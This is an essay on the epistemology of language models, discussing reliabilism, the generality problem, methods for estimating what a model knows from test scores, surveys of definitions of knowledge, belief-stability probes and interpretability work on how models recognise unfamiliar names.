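When a room falls below 20 degrees, a metal strip in its thermostat bends and switches on the heating. The thermostat is reliable and uses information to guide what it does, so on a literal reading of Stalnaker's account it knows that the room is cold. Only Paul's belief condition can rule this out. The bent strip has one cause and one effect, and physics explains both without mentioning what the strip represents. If a state counted as a belief merely because it led to the right response, every reliable switch would know something.

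Suppose a pupil has memorised a list of state capitals. She believes what she recites, the list is accurate and her memory is good. Most of us would say she knows that Austin is the capital of Texas, even if she has never seen a map. She can know the answer by having memorised it, but it matters where the list came from. If her teacher had guessed the capitals and happened to get Texas right, the pupil would be right by luck.

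The mimicry argument applies to the pupil too, since she would have repeated whatever her teacher wrote. People get most of their knowledge of distant places from others, and a reliabilist can accept this as long as the sources are dependable. Sources on state capitals are dependable because many writers had independent reasons to get them right. A rumour that a thousand websites copied from one another is a much worse source, even if a model has seen it many times.

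An encyclopedia is more accurate than most people, but it doesn't use the facts it contains. A reader does that, for example by looking up Austin and buying a ticket there. The encyclopedia fails Paul's belief condition and Stalnaker's requirement that a knower be able to act on the information. A language model also stores facts, but an instance that plans a visit to the Texas state capitol itself uses the fact that the capitol is in Austin.

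A model that invents some of its answers is harder to judge. Suppose it gets 99% of 900 questions about famous places right but only 20% of 100 questions about the birthplaces of minor novelists, because it often makes up a birthplace. Did it know the 20 birthplaces it got right? It is 91% reliable at answering questions in general, with 911 right out of 1,000, but only 20% reliable at answering questions about minor novelists. We can describe the process behind any belief broadly or narrowly, and each description may give a different figure for its reliability. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The narrow description seems better here if the model recalls places but invents birthplaces, because those are different processes, but we can't tell from the total score whether it does this.

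A model that makes up some answers may still know other things. Cappelen and Dever use the term "performance–existence fallacy" for inferring from a system's mistakes and odd behaviour that it has no cognitive abilities, and they point out that children make things up too. But the made-up answers do make the model a poor source. A witness who fills gaps in her memory with guesses may still know what she saw, but a jury that can't tell which parts she guessed doesn't gain that knowledge from her testimony.

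### When a simple rule competes with knowledge

Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject the idea that models have instrumental knowledge. They point out that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. People know things by means of such tools, and Goddu and colleagues think language models are also tools, with no tasks of their own. The comparison works well for an encyclopedia. But a guide dog is also bred and trained to perform its owner's tasks, and it knows where the kerb is. Goddu and colleagues could answer that the dog has goals of its own, such as food and company. Their objection would then be that models lack goals, rather than that they are tools, and whether models have goals is part of the dispute about whether they have beliefs.

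Goddu and colleagues also argue that predicting something is different from understanding it. Someone watching lights on a wall repeatedly turn green, yellow and then red could predict that green comes after red without knowing that a traffic light outside makes the pattern, or what would change it. Goddu and colleagues think that people learn about causes through their own and others' purposeful actions, and that no amount of prediction could replace this.

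A reliabilist can accept the example and still say that the observer, after enough repetitions, knows green will come next without knowing why. Similarly, a model could know that Austin is the capital of Texas with little understanding of what a capital is. A model's training text also contains far more information about causes than a row of lights does, including reports of what happened when someone intervened. A coding agent that changes a program and runs it again also learns the effects of its own actions.

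Some philosophers think that knowing even a simple fact takes more than reliability. In 1980, Laurence BonJour imagined a man with a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance and no evidence that he has it. The man comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Many people deny that he knows this, since for all he can tell it is only a hunch. Lottery tickets are another standard example. If your ticket has one chance in a million, your belief that it will lose is almost certainly true, yet it sounds wrong to say before the draw that you know it. A review published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science remarks that many philosophers will wonder why Kornblith ignored apparent counterexamples to reliabilism.

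If these judgements are right, a model that only follows a reliable rule is in the clairvoyant's position, because it answers "Austin" with nothing to support the answer. Kornblith would give these judgements little weight, because he thinks that intuitions about imaginary cases are useful at the start of an investigation but should give way once we have a good theory based on evidence. A strict demand for reasons is also hard to reconcile with ordinary memory. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia have forgotten how they learned it. They may have one reason left, which is that they know their memory for such things is good.

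The behaviour-rule objection succeeds only if following the rule means the model lacks something knowledge requires. On Paul's conditions, a model doesn't know the answer if its rule works without anything we could call a belief, or if a rule such as "always name the first city mentioned" happens to work only on the test. But if knowledge is true belief from a reliable process, and the model has the belief, then a sceptic who says it "just looks the answer up" has explained how it knows. Cappelen and Dever make a similar point about the word "just" with the example of a hundred-dollar bill, which is dyed linen and cotton but is also worth a hundred dollars. If knowledge requires reasons or understanding, the sceptic has a stronger case, because a lookup may supply neither.

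The same reasoning applies to the story about the wine. If a model has a belief about where David will go, it might have formed it using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. The rule is reliable in ordinary cases, so the model could know that David will go to the garage without representing what David believes.

### What a score shows

Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right. If it always answers correctly when it knows and guesses at random when it doesn't, the number of answers it knows, K, follows from this equation:

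K + (100 − K) ÷ 2 = 80

This gives K = 60. The model guessed on the other 40 questions and got 20 of them right by luck. The estimate is rough, since a model that knew 60 answers might well score 75 or 85 on another day, giving estimates of 50 or 70.

We can check for random guessing by asking every question in a second wording. The model should get both versions of the 60 known questions right. It should also guess both versions right for a quarter of the other 40, giving 60 + 10 = 70 pairs with both answers right.

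This inference fails if the model has a fixed bias towards "yes". Suppose it says "yes" whenever it doesn't know, and "yes" happens to be correct for half of those 40 questions. It still scores 80, but it now gives the same answer to both wordings of each question, so it gets both wordings right in 80 pairs. Anyone who treats consistency as proof of knowledge will then credit it with 20 answers it doesn't know. If "yes" is the right answer to 80 of the 100 questions, a model that always says "yes" scores 80 with perfect consistency and need not know any of the answers.

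The remedy is to reword the question so that the right answer is reversed. We could ask "Is Austin the capital of Texas?" and then "Is the capital of Texas a city other than Austin?" A model that says "yes" to both gets only one right.

| What the model does when it doesn't know | Both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Says "yes"; the second wording keeps the right answer | 80 | 0 | 20 |
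| Says "yes"; the second wording reverses the right answer | 60 | 40 | 0 |

The calculation treats every answer the model reliably gets right as known, even if some other cue in the questions happens to point to the right answer throughout the test. It also treats every wrong answer as an unlucky guess, although a model that has learned something false may get a question about it wrong in every wording.

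### Consistency with related answers

Researchers have often said that a model knows a fact if it completes a single sentence correctly, such as "The capital of Germany is". Fierro and colleagues point out that a model may complete that sentence with "Berlin" but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". They collected five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and surveyed 105 people about them. About half of the respondents were philosophers, and just over a third were computer scientists.

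| To know something is to have | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| A true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| A true belief with a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| A state of its own kind, which we can't define in terms of belief | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| A belief that comes from intellectual virtue, which includes aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
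| A belief that helps one to make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

For their own tests, Fierro and colleagues make the first definition much stricter. A model must also believe everything that follows from the fact and nothing that conflicts with it. They tested Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on the fact that platypuses are mammals. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by the strict definition the model didn't know that they are.

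The model met two of the other definitions of knowledge. When Fierro and colleagues asked for a step-by-step explanation, it gave correct reasons for classing platypuses as mammals despite their exceptional features, so it had a justification. And since "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always true, its beliefs would usually lead to correct predictions. The strict definition seems too demanding, since people who know about penguins still say that birds fly, and no mathematician believes everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic.

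The definition that appealed most to philosophers is also hard to apply, because researchers would have to show that the model reached its answer by aiming at the truth. Fierro and colleagues describe one partial method, which is to discard answers that the model gets right without the crucial part of the question. If a model still says "Austin" after we delete "Dallas" from the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it was only guessing.

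In the survey, 11% of philosophers said yes when asked whether language models know anything now, and 54% said no. Computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. More people in both groups thought that models could know things in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists). These answers concern the models of 2024. Kornblith would add that surveying what people think knowledge is doesn't establish what it is.

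A more recent experiment, reported in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026), tested whether a model's support for one statement survives when other statements are taken into account. The paper gives the example of a model that strongly supports both "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its support for the Norway statement is then more fragile than its support for the Paris statement, although the two are equally strong when considered separately.

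They trained a probe to sort statements into those the model takes to be true, those it takes to be false and those it takes to be neither. For each statement P that the model takes to be true, they had it process sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x is any other statement that it doesn't take to be false. The stability of P is then:

(number of x for which the probability of P given x stays above a threshold) ÷ (number of x tried)

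The threshold is the lowest probability of truth that the probe gave to any statement it classed as believed. If the researchers tried 200 statements as x and P stayed above the threshold for 150 of them, P's stability would be 0.75.

Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, average stability was typically 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The probability a model gave a statement on its own explained less than half of the variation in the statement's stability. Dies and colleagues then argued with the models repeatedly. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the models changed their less stable beliefs more than stable ones that had started out equally probable.

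This matters to a reliabilist, because a process that stops giving true answers once someone mentions Sweden is less reliable than it looks. But stability is no substitute for truth, since people hold some false beliefs very firmly. The usual doubts about probes also apply to these results.

### Recognising what one does not know

Tests usually give no credit for admitting ignorance. On a 100-question test, a model that answered only the 60 questions it knew would score 60. If it guessed the other 40 and got about half of them right, it would score about 80. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, guessing would bring the score to about 80 − 20 = 60, the same as leaving those questions blank. Saying "I don't know" would score better than guessing only if the penalty were larger.

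A model's confidence is an imperfect guide to what it knows, but work that Anthropic published in 2025 suggests how a model can sometimes recognise its own ignorance. Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, declined to answer by default. When a question named a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a pattern of activity associated with known names suppressed this default and the model answered. It declined to answer a question about an unknown name, Michael Batkin. When the researchers altered the model's activity so that it treated the name as known, it claimed that Batkin played chess. They suggest that some false answers that models give without such intervention arise in the same way, when the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person.

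An ant can know its way home without being able to recognise what it doesn't know, so a reliabilist need not require this ability of a model. But the ability helps with the generality problem. If a model answers only when it has the relevant fact stored, its answers about minor novelists come from a reliable process, even if it declines most of the questions. A model that answers whenever the name looks familiar will sometimes give a birthplace it never learned, and if that birthplace is correct, the model is right only by luck.
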